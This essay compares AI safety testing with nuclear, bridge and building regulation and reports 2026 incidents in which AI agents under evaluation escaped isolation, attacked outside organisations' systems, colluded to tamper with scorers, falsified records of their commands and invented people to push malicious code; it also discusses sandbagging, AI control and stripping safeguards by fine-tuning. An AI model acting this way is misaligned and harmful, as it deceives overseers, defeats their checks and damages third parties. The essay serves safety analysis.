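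The design basis threat turns the open-ended question of whether a plant is safe from attack into a specification. It does not require plant owners to defend against the armed forces of an enemy state. At least once every three years, mock attackers try to get through a plant's defences in an exercise that the Commission oversees. Infrastructure regulators have therefore dealt with intelligent opponents for decades without giving up on written requirements and tests. They have also faced a version of evaluation awareness, because a plant gets advance notice of the exercise and its guards may be better prepared than on an ordinary night.

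AI developers could apply this method to human misuse fairly directly. A regulator might require that a model's safeguards hold against someone with no scientific training, a week to spend and access to any jailbreak published online. Red teams work from threat models of this kind, and a design basis threat would make one of them the minimum for all developers.

A design basis threat is harder to write for the model itself. The Commission can estimate attackers' abilities from intelligence reports and past attacks. With a new AI model, the test is meant to discover those abilities, and a model that sandbags will appear less capable than it is. Each improvement to the model also makes it a more capable potential attacker, whereas strengthening a plant's fence does not strengthen its attackers. The mock attackers at a nuclear plant are on the inspectors' side and try their best to win, but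 a hostile model playing the attacker would have a reason to lose.

Developers can avoid part of this difficulty by assuming the worst about the model's aims and testing only whether their monitoring and access controls would contain it. Redwood Research works on this approach, which it calls AI control. Nuclear sites treat insiders similarly, vetting and watching them and keeping them away from equipment they don't need. But these tests show at most that the safeguards would stop a model of a certain ability, so developers still need a measure of ability they can trust.

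### When tests reach real organisations

Bridge engineers close a bridge to traffic before a load test so that nobody is on it if it fails. In 2026, several AI developers and testers discovered that they had not isolated their tests in this way.

The largest incident took place at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in a cybersecurity evaluation in July got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

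METR and Redwood Research used transcripts from OpenAI to investigate how the models had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings, reporting that about 1,200 agents, copies of a model that act on their own with software tools, helped each other cheat through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. This weakens the case for using one copy of a model to monitor another.

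The attack was a reaction to the test. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Most already had the answers, but they had obtained them by cheating and expected the scorer to check for that. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. The test's difficulty also contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their channel.

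In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents also deliberately falsified the record of what their commands had produced. The investigators found only obvious trial runs of this falsification and did not see agents alter the original transcripts. Still, a load test has no equivalent, because a pile cannot change the gauge reading. The investigation covered only the agents' conduct over one week in July and did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

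An engineer stops loading a bridge when the readings depart from the calculation, but OpenAI continued testing its models despite similar warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May. After a security incident in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed the evaluations without understanding what the agents had been doing.

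Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 of the company's own evaluation runs found six in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the access. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it was using, they were connected to the real internet and reached the organisations' systems without breaking out of the environment.

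Testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave too well. Here the models mistook real systems for part of a test, and did harm as a result. The three incidents involved three models, which responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
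- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

Anthropic sees a possible sign of progress in the newest model's behaviour, but cautions that these were isolated cases and not a controlled comparison. One model stopping once is very little evidence. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

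Google's case was similar. In May its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular. Google confirmed this in September after a newspaper report. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google says that the model stopped each time after identifying the companies as real, and that no harm resulted. ETV Bharat reports that Google had seen no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is generous, given that the model broke into three companies. Meta has also disclosed an incident, and said that its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* links Irregular to the Meta tests too, so a fault at one contractor may have affected at least three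 developers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its test to the internet to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that it gave to seven models in July. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. The project's human maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. AISI cannot yet tell when, or whether, the agents understood that their actions were real.

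These tests were in some ways more dangerous than ordinary use. To measure the most a model can do, testers often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the released version, and Anthropic says its filters would have prevented the behaviour it found. Foundation engineers also go beyond normal conditions to measure a pile's full strength, but they load a spare pile to failure at a site they control. AISI and Anthropic tested systems that could act on computers anywhere, and the people who ran those computers had not agreed to take part.

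Testers can reduce the danger by sealing off the test, but a sealed environment is easier to recognise as a test. Making it more realistic gives the model better reasons to dismiss a real company as part of the scenario, as Mythos 5 did with real systems. AISI is keeping some realism, with tighter limits on what agents can reach and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It will also have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI thinks containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside.

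## Whether to test the model, the product or the whole system

Testing Anthropic's models alone could not have revealed the internet connection that let them reach real companies in 2026. In construction, several parties share the checking. A steel mill tests samples of its steel and certifies their strength. An engineer checks each beam against the load it will carry. An authority then approves the finished building for a stated use, such as offices. Nobody certifies the steel as safe, because that depends on what the buyer makes with it, which could be a hospital roof or a gun.

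### Steel, beam or building

A general-purpose model is like steel in that its developer sells it for uses that nobody has listed. If this comparison is right, the developer should measure and publish the model's properties, and the companies that build products on it should do most of the safety testing. A model that a supplier has adapted to summarise patients' notes is more like a beam, because it has a known job and the supplier can test it against a specification. A public chatbot is closer to a finished building. The company that developed the model usually built the chatbot too, so it has to test the whole product. OpenAI is in the position of both steelmaker and builder, since it sells other companies access to its models and also runs ChatGPT.

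In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, call testing the model "upstream" and testing in a particular use "downstream". Traditional safety engineering is downstream. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people who may move unexpectedly. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

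Car makers have a procedure for analysing a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. Their standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three researchers advised on one such part, a flat electric motor. A car might have a motor for each wheel, a motor for each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors only at the rear. Analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

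A model's benchmark scores also tell the buyer less than a steel certificate does. An engineer can calculate a beam's strength from the certified strength of its steel, but nobody can calculate a medical product's failure rate from its model's benchmark scores, so the product's maker has to test again.

### The phishing email

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about a model's safety can't be answered without specifying the context. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or file. The email may say only that a deadline is near and that the details are attached, which an honest colleague could also write. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could reliably stop the model from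 writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

They find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask about is ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist could use a model that wrote only true statements to summarise the news accurately, then add the misleading context separately.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and website blocklists. They think red teams should find out what new things a model lets attackers do, early enough for defenders to prepare, instead of asking whether it can be misused, since it always can be. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that builds the best possible hacking system from its own model may only prove that it is selling something dangerous that it can't fix.

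They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also apply the argument mainly to misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents.

The same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) therefore proposes that developers verify their users and give sensitive answers only to those with a legitimate need. Testers would then have to examine the identity checks as well as the model. The proposal is only an outline, and it offers no protection once a developer has published a model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model without the checks.

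*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the product or its surroundings, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The correction is modest, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that red teaming and aligning models were not useless.

A more serious objection is that a model's general abilities also create more ways for it to fail or for people to misuse it, as Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. If a model can break into computers without help, every product built on it starts with that ability. The models that attacked Hugging Face had no malicious user to supply the harmful context. Siddiqui and colleagues want hard limits on what models can do, and sort the methods into those that act on the training data, on the model's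 parameters and on the system around it. A company that only buys access to a model can usually apply only the methods that act on the surrounding system.

Defects in cement spread in a similar way. In February 1974, roof beams collapsed over a school swimming pool in Stepney, London. They contained high-alumina cement, which had lost much of its strength. Engineers then had to check other buildings across Britain that contained the same cement, work that a better test of the material would have made unnecessary. Most of those buildings were sound. The danger depended heavily on the building as well as the cement, because high-alumina cement loses strength faster in warm, damp air, such as the air above a swimming pool.

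AI testing could follow the same division. Developers would test for abilities that are dangerous in almost any product, such as breaking into computers, because only they can examine and change the model before it spreads. Product makers would test what the model does with their own files, tools and customers. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the phishing email, but their argument gives developers no reason to skip testing for these dangerous abilities.

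### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Testing the model and then the product can still miss accidents that arise from interactions between parts that each work correctly. System safety is an engineering approach that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and organisations. American engineers developed it for ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s. Its best-known advocate is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

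Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, separates safety from reliability. A reliable part keeps doing what its specification requires. She describes a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water at a low flow, as instructed, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

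Every part had worked as specified, so the sensor, the valves and the program would each have passed a separate test. If the engineers had thought of this sequence, they could have prevented the accident by requiring the computer to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

More reliability can even reduce safety. Leveson notes that building a tank to withstand a higher pressure relative to its working pressure makes a rupture less likely, but often creates new dangers of explosion or chemical reaction if the tank does rupture. An engineer who looked only at the factor of safety would count the change as an improvement.

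Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied Leveson's ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). One of his examples is software that predicts crime, whose developers may adjust the model until it passes a mathematical test of fairness. But if officers already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and developers may later train the model on those arrests. That training would bring the bias back, and a test of the model's outputs before release would not reveal it.

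Dobbe also discusses a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the system could not identify a lorry crossing the road and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Engineers could have discovered the first fault by testing the software, but they would have had to watch people use the car to discover the second.

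Dobbe proposes starting with the losses that must not happen and working back to the conditions that would lead to them. Engineers then set constraints on the software, its operators and the organisation to keep the system out of those conditions. The controller, whether a person or a program, needs the power to act, a way to observe the process, an adequate model of it and a goal that includes the constraints. Dobbe finds all of this missing from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials using a risk-scoring system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Nobody had designed the system to account for what a false accusation would do to a family.

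Dobbe concedes that these methods don't transfer easily, because AI is so flexible that people struggle to define the constraints. He returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report. His approach extends testing to the organisation that uses the AI. Dietterich (2018) similarly argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation, a term researchers use for groups, such as aircraft carrier crews, that do dangerous work with few accidents.

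### Dams, nuclear plants and AI agents

After the Three Mile Island accident, Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, developed a way to tell which systems need this wider analysis. His encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, summarises the method, which uses two dimensions.

Interaction describes how parts affect one another. In a linear system, parts interact in an expected order, and operators can see what has gone wrong. In a complex system, parts share connections and feed back into each other, and operators depend on indirect readings. Coupling describes how much slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, processes run in a fixed order and can't wait, while a loosely coupled one gives people time to pause, change the order or find a substitute.

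| | Linear interaction | Complex interaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines | Universities |

If part of a dam fails, engineers can understand the failure, though they may be unable to stop it. Checking the parts therefore deals with much of the danger. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but they faced all four with misleading readings, followed their training and made things worse. Perrow thought such accidents were rare but inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Where one accident could kill hundreds of people, he wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign the system.

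Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider Perrow's view too pessimistic. They say the only engineering solution he considered was redundancy (adding backup parts), which makes a system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Engineers can instead remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers loosen the coupling by keeping aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake.

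Dulac and colleagues are equally critical of research on high-reliability organisations. Its main examples, such as air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers, are fairly simple and loosely coupled, and their staff understand almost every technical aspect of the work. This weakens Dietterich's advice, since no organisation understands a large language model that well.

Several papers place AI near nuclear plants in complexity and coupling, though none measures either. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists strong coupling among the risks of AI agents that work together, because agents that are too closely linked and too similar can amplify errors and spread bad behavior quickly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for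 Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends traditional risk management for linear risks and Leveson's hazard analysis method for the others.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) adds that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to an AI deployment has to describe the interactions it actually contains. A model that drafts replies about electricity bills, which a clerk reads before sending, is loosely coupled and easy to follow. A thousand copies of the same model that exchange messages, write code and run it immediately are much more like a nuclear reactor. Testing the model alone can't distinguish these cases. The company that deploys the model can loosen the coupling, for instance by making agents wait for approval before they act.

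### After opening day

A building's approval covers a particular use. Under the usual American codes, an owner who changes the use needs a new certificate of occupancy, because the new use may put a heavier load on the same structure. Under ASCE 7, engineers design an office floor for 50 pounds per square foot and a library stack room for 150, so filling the office with bookshelves triples the design load.

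Bridges also need checking even when their use hasn't changed. The United States introduced national inspection standards after the Silver Bridge, between West Virginia and Ohio, collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people. Under the Federal Highway Administration's 2022 version, inspectors must normally examine a highway bridge at least every 24 months. The limit drops to 12 months if a main part of the bridge, or the erosion around its foundations, is rated serious or worse. It can rise to 48 months for some bridges in good condition, and to 72 months where a state uses an approved risk-based method.

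Developers and users change models and the systems around them in ways that can make earlier test results obsolete, even though a model's parameters don't physically deteriorate.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, much as cutting a doorway through a load-bearing wall changes a building's structure. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* describes experiments in which researchers used a few adversarial training examples to bypass a model's safety training. Removing the safeguards could cost as little as $200. Once they are removed, the developer's earlier measurements of how often the model refuses harmful requests no longer apply.

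New tools, like the bookshelves in the office, change what the model can do without changing the model itself. The Centre reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI found that added tools and supporting software could introduce dangerous abilities, including deception and hacking. Earlier tests may still describe the model's answers, but they are little help in predicting what it will do with a web browser or a company's payment system.

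Adding agents to a deployment is like adding lorries to a bridge, except that agents can influence each other's aims. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a small group of agents may be able to steer a larger population by communicating with it. Testers therefore can't predict the behaviour of 1,000 agents by multiplying the results for one.

In a silent update, a developer replaces a model with a new version under the same name, much as a landlord might replace a building's beams without telling the tenants. A company that has tested a product built on the model may then be selling a different product without knowing it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, which the company's release tests had not specifically measured. Developers can reduce this problem by offering dated versions that don't change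 and by giving notice before they retire one.

Bridge inspectors work to a calendar because corrosion and cracking are gradual. Most changes to AI systems happen on a particular day, so the rule for a change of use suits them better, and would require a new test whenever somebody alters the model, its tools or the scale of its use. Regular tests would still be useful because people keep inventing new jailbreaks, which can work on a model that has not changed. Developers could also borrow from the observational method and decide in advance which results would make them restrict or withdraw a model.

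### Too late and too early

Some critics think that testing a system at release is too late. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) objected to policies under which a company builds a system, evaluates it and then either releases it or sends it back for more work.

One of his two reasons is that tests of a finished AI don't reliably show how it will behave after release. He gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. It learned instead to move between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. His other reason is that an advanced AI could do serious harm while developers are still building or testing it. It might copy itself to other computers or manipulate staff into giving it access.

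Only the second of these reasons shows that the test comes too late. Holding unreliable tests earlier won't help. The second reason was largely a prediction in 2023, but it looks much stronger now that models under test have attacked Hugging Face. Korzekwa still thought product-style rules could plausibly form part of a wider approach, though he declined to propose one.

In his Centre for Future Generations article, David Janků adds that a developer may decide not to release a model it finds dangerous, but the model could still be stolen or leaked. He cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. Janků wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require guarantees of safety before development starts. This would be hard to apply because there is no model to test before training, so officials would have to judge plans and forecasts. He also argues that some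 dangerous abilities appear only after release, but this is a better argument for monitoring models in use than for acting before development.

Construction has a precedent for early checks. In most cities a builder needs a permit before starting work, and inspectors visit while the structure is still visible. Leveson cites an estimate that engineers make 70% to 90% of safety-related design decisions early in a project. People who compare AI with buildings tend to mention only the inspection before opening. Some recent AI bills go further and cover developers' internal use of their models.

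Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the opposite criticism in a Fortune commentary, *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). He argues that what matters is how a system behaves in use, and that testing before release comes too early to show this. Regulators would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting, and they can't test a model with a tool that nobody has invented yet.

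Stoica proposes an "AI Safety Management System" based on three principles. Independent assessors would continuously examine how AI behaves in the real world, with tests before release as a baseline. Rules would target only demonstrable harms, so anything illegal for a person would stay illegal when an AI does it. Obligations would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure, and companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly would get legal protection. Stoica co-founded several technology companies, including Databricks and Arena, so whatever rules governments choose would affect him.

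He is right about the unknown tools, and the effects of fine-tuning and silent updates support him. But his comparison with people is weaker than he suggests. He cites driving and medicine as activities that society regulates through outcomes, yet drivers and doctors must pass examinations before they start, as he acknowledges by mentioning "baseline qualifications". His second principle also fits badly with engineering practice, since building codes forbid weak beams before anyone is hurt. Aviation has well-established safety management systems but doesn't treat them as a substitute for approval. US airlines must run such a system, and the aircraft they fly still need certification before carrying passengers.

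## Nuclear plants, numerical risk limits and safety cases

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor has to rely mainly on analysis to convince a regulator that the reactor is safe, because nobody can test one by letting it melt down. Nuclear regulators have also specified how often they would tolerate an accident, and Stuart Russell starts from nuclear risk when he proposes a risk limit for AI.

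### How regulators judge a reactor

In the United States, the applicant submits a safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It covers a list of design basis accidents, which the plant must withstand without serious harm to the public. A standard example is a sudden break in the largest pipe of the cooling system. Engineers calculate what would follow, and they must assume that the worst single failure in the emergency equipment also occurs, such as a pump that doesn't start. Under NRC rules, the calculation must show that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).

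This shows whether the plant would cope with the accidents on the list, but not how often any accident would happen. Engineers estimate the frequency with probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates it from the probabilities of the events that cause accidents. They draw an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. For each possible failure, they draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

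Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 50 years and then needs at least one of two diesel generators to run its cooling pumps. Each generator fails for reasons of its own once in 50 attempts, so both do so together once in 2,500. Contaminated fuel, which would stop both, turns up once in 1,000 attempts. Together these give a failure probability of 1.4 in 1,000. If the crew then fails one time in ten to restore power before the batteries run out, the frequency of core damage by this route is:

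1/50 × 1.4/1,000 × 1/10 = 2.8 in a million per year

That is about once in 360,000 years. The fuel accounts for more than two thirds of this frequency, so separate fuel tanks would lower it more than better generators would. Engineers add up the frequencies of many such sequences to get the plant's core damage frequency. They can then extend the calculation to the release of radioactive material and the resulting deaths.

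In 1986 the NRC set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident. The NRC uses simpler yearly frequencies to judge whether plants meet its goals, and other regulators have their own.

| Regulator | Event | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, United States | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 |
| NRC, United States | Large release from a new reactor | 1 in 1 million |
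| STUK, Finland | Core damage at a new reactor | 1 in 100,000 |
| STUK, Finland | Large release from a new reactor | 1 in 2 million |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation, UK | Accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000, with an objective of 1 in 10 million |

The actual rate of core damage has been higher than the goals. At least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, though these were older designs and the three at Fukushima melted down for the same reason.

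### Barriers that fail together

Reactor designers put several barriers between the fuel and the public, an approach they call defence in depth. Suppose an accident has to get past three barriers, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million demands.

Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all of them, such as a flood. If p is the failure probability of one barrier and β is the fraction of failures with a shared cause, then:

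probability that all three fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the shared cause contributes 1 in 1,000 and the independent failures less than 1 in a million. The probability that all the barriers fail is therefore about a thousand times higher than the figure from simple multiplication. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly help. Engineers would have to reduce the shared fraction from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 10,000 to get back to roughly the original figure.

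At Fukushima in March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high, more than twice the height the plant was designed to withstand, flooded nearly all the emergency generators. Most of them stood in basements, where the same wave could reach backups that had seemed independent.

David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wants AI companies to adopt this layered approach. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that he called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before frontier releases. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he made the argument in The Atlantic, with aviation and nuclear power as his models.

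AI developers already use layers of protection. A chatbot might combine a model trained to refuse dangerous requests with one filter on users' inputs and another on the model's answers. As with the paired detectors that Dalrymple and colleagues described, developers can multiply the layers' miss rates to estimate how often all of them fail only if the errors are independent, and a request disguised as a scene from a novel may get past all three. An attacker who finds such a disguise can also reuse it, so the failures won't be random.

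Developers can measure some of this overlap. If two filters each miss 100 of 10,000 harmful test requests and their errors are independent, they should have about one miss in common. If they share ten misses, roughly a tenth of their failures have a common cause. If the testers left out a way of disguising harmful requests, the test can't show whether both filters are weak to it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on decades of work on critical systems in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They have little doubt that backups of different designs make a system more reliable, but say it is very difficult to show by how much. They recommend guards, which are simple, thoroughly checked devices that monitor a complicated system from outside. A reactor's protection system, for example, needs only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, to determine whether the core is within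 its safe range.

For an AI agent, a guard might be a network switch that allows connections only to listed addresses. Clever wording has no effect on the switch, but network controls can still fail. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got past their network controls, and a misunderstanding left Anthropic's test environment open to the internet.

Power grid planners use the "N-1" criterion, which does not involve probabilities. A grid with N components must keep working after it loses any one of them. Planners simulate the loss of each line, transformer and generator, and check that the remaining components stay within their limits. If three lines share 900 megawatts and each can carry 500, losing one leaves each of the others carrying 450, which is within the limit. If they share 1,200 megawatts, each remaining line must carry 600, and the overload may shut them down too. After a real failure, operators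 adjust the grid so that it can survive the next one.

The N-1 rule gives less protection when one neglected problem disables several components. In August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees within an hour. The operators' alarm system had failed, and the blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. AI developers could apply the rule by switching off each safeguard in turn and testing whether the others are enough. They would learn which safeguards are essential without having to estimate a failure rate.

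### Russell's limit for AI

Russell bases a limit for AI risk on the meltdown risk that society accepts. He told Whitworth in late 2025 (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*) that if a one in ten million chance of a meltdown each year is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The heads of AI companies have put the risk from their technology at 10% to 25%, so he concludes that these systems are far too dangerous to allow.

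Reports differ on the meltdown figure Russell gives. The New World's *Germansplaining*, a column about a talk he gave in Munich, puts it at one in a million a year. According to Mint, he said in New Delhi that European plants must stay below one in ten million. Of the three sources, only Whitworth quotes Russell stating the figure, and there he offers it as an assumption ("If we think..."), not as a regulator's rule.

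Neither number matches the regulators' meltdown limits in the table. One in a million is the NRC's goal for a large release from a new reactor, and one in ten million is the UK objective for accidents that kill at least 100 people. The American and Finnish figures for core damage are 100 to 1,000 times looser than one in ten million. Russell may have been thinking of releases, or of the calculated performance of modern designs, which is often much better than the rules require.

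The mistake hardly affects his conclusion. If he had started from the NRC's 1 in 10,000 and tightened it by the same factor of 10 to 100, his limit for extinction would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. A 10% risk would still be at least 10,000 times too high.

His figures for how far AI exceeds his limit are less consistent. He told Whitworth that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, but a risk of 10% to 25% is 10 million to 25 million times his limit. In New Delhi he said "10 to 50 million". These figures also compare a total risk with a yearly limit. A 25% chance spread evenly over 20 years is about 1.4% a year, which is still more than a million times his limit of one in 100 million. The 25% came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. According to Whitworth, Amodei was answering a question about catastrophic harm to humanity, which is a wider category than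 extinction.

A limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown is harder to justify. At the UK objective, accidents that kill 100 people would cause an average of one death every 100,000 years. Extinction at one in 100 million a year would cause an average of 80 deaths every year. To match the nuclear average, the limit would have to be about 1 in 800 trillion a year, and nobody could demonstrate that any system met it. The New World reports a more workable basis, Russell's comparison of one in 100 million to the risk from an asteroid. By that reasoning, AI should add little to a danger people already live with.

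Bloomfield and Rushby treat tolerable risk as a social and political question about who bears the risk and who benefits, which calculation cannot settle. They note that people tolerate car deaths more readily than train or aircraft deaths, and that Britain developed its approach to tolerable risk through a public inquiry into nuclear safety. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell urges governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

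AI companies are helping to loosen the nuclear standards that Russell wants to apply to them. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) reports that their demand for electricity has put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators to reconsider established methods, including the principle that operators should keep radiation risks as low as reasonably achievable even when they already meet the limits.

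### What would go into the calculation

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate for themselves the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology call this probability the "Compton constant", as *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports. His precedent is Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb. Compton said in a 1959 interview that he had approved the bomb's first test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million.

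Tegmark's own estimate is 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He thinks it is "not enough to say ‘we feel good about it’", and hopes that companies using the same method would create political pressure for safety rules.

The physicists of 1945 could compare the energy that fusion in the air would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Tegmark's group had no equivalent theory. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models of different strengths play games in which one side tried to oversee the other, and rated them much as chess players are rated. They estimated that oversight of a system rated 400 points above its overseer would succeed about 52% of the time in a debating game and 9% in a war game. These results are useful for comparing methods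 of oversight, but a game has fixed rules and a known winner, so it takes a lot of judgement to get from win rates to a 90% chance of losing control of the world.

Reactor engineers have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and well-tested physics to predict what happens after a failure. AI developers would have to find substitutes for both.

AI developers could use test results to show that the risk of an AI taking control is below one in 100 million, but by the 3/n rule they would need about 300 million trials without a failure. Each trial would have to resemble a real opportunity to take control, and nobody knows how to stage even one convincingly. Developers could instead ask experts to estimate the risk. Russell says that engineers at leading companies have told him it is 60% or 70%, while the companies' heads say 10% to 25%, and neither group has a track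 record that shows whose estimates are better.

Near misses are a more promising source of evidence. The NRC reviews incidents at American plants and estimates the probability that each would have led to core damage. AI developers could do the same for the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, by listing which safeguards failed and estimating how likely the remaining ones were to stop something worse. This could show that a risk is far above the limit, but not that it is below one in 100 million, because a few years without a serious accident are compatible with much higher rates.

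Even a careful calculation could be wrong, and at such low limits the chance of an error matters more than the calculated risk. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 100 million, but there is a 5% chance that the method is mistaken and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 20,000. To claim a risk of 1 in 100 million, the developer would also need to be nearly certain that the method is correct.

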